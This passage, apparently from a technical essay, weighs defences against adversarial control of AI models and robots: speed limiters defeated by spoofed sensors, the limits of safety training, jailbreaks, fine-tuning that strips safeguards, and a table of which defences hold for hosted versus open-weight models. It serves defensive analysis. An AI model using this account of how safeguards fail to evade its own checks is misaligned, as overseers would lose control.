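A robot's designer can cap its speed by putting a limiter between the controller and the motors. The cap holds for every input and limits the damage a collision can do. A 1.5-kilogram drone carries 300 joules of kinetic energy at 20 metres per second, but only 3 joules at 2 metres per second.

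The limiter blocks only forbidden commands, so an attacker who can make the controller produce any sequence of actions, as in Theorem 4.2, can still make it produce any sequence of permitted ones. For example, a drone limited to low speeds can still fly to the wrong place, and an arm limited to one centimetre per step can still move a metre in 100 steps.

To keep a robot out of a certain area, the limit has to depend on where the robot is. A robot that can brake at a metres per second squared, and is d metres from the edge of the area, can stop in time only if its speed is at most

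√(2ad).

If a is 4 and d is 2, the limit is 4 metres per second, ignoring any delay before the brakes work. But the limiter relies on a sensor to measure d. If an attacker makes that sensor report 8 metres instead of 2, the limiter will allow 8 metres per second, and the robot will still be moving at about 6.9 metres per second when it reaches the edge. The limiter therefore needs a sensor that the attacker can't fool by the same means as the controller's camera.

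### Whether the theorem shows that safety training is insufficient

For chatbots, surjectivity adds little support to the conclusion that safety training is "not a sufficient line of defense on its own", although Jiang and Haghtalab take it as further evidence. A model that refused every harmful request anyone could type would still be surjective over free embeddings, so the theorem is compatible with safety training that works perfectly for ordinary users. The theorem also holds for models without any safety training, so it can't be used to measure how much the training helps.

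The stronger evidence for additional defences is empirical. People keep finding jailbreaks for models trained to refuse, and a modest amount of fine-tuning removes most safeguards. These facts would justify such defences even if transformers were not surjective.

The theorem implies that no amount of safety training can make a stack of pre-normalised layers safe for every list of input vectors. This matters most when an attacker can set continuous inputs but can't change the weights, as might happen with a robot's sensors.

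Output checks can remove outputs from the system's range, which the theorem shows that training the model can't do. They may not work better in practice, though, because most of them are themselves trained networks that make mistakes.

### When the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filter, set its embeddings and choose how it samples. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and the user can change the weights too. Removing material from the training data has held up best, because fine-tuning can't recover facts the model never learned, and the attacker has to find them elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that open-weight models may also need monitoring and other measures outside the model.

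A provider that keeps the weights private can use data filtering more flexibly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without sensitive material, then giving only trusted users a version that can look that material up in a database.

| Defence | What it changes | Hosted service, text only | Hosted service that also accepts pictures or other continuous inputs | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
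| Training to refuse | Which inputs work and how hard they are to find | Helps, but users find jailbreaks | Weaker, because continuous inputs are easier to search | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | How far hidden states must move | Helps against some prompt attacks | May help, but the tests covered only text models | Even harmless fine-tuning can remove it |
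| Filtering the training data | Whether the model can supply the content | Helps unless the user or a search tool supplies it | Same | Survives best, but fails if the attacker fine-tunes the model and supplies the facts |
| Input restrictions | What the user can enter | Remove free embeddings and chosen noise | Partly given up | Lost |
| Random sampling | Whether the input determines the output | Makes exact long texts harder to force, but allows repeated attempts | Same | The user can turn it off |
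| Output filter | Which outputs reach the user | Can be strong, but has gaps | Same, if it also checks the other inputs | The user can leave it out |
| Limits on a robot's actions | Which commands reach the motors | Hold if the limiter's own measurements are reliable | Same | Hold only if the user can't alter or bypass the limiter |
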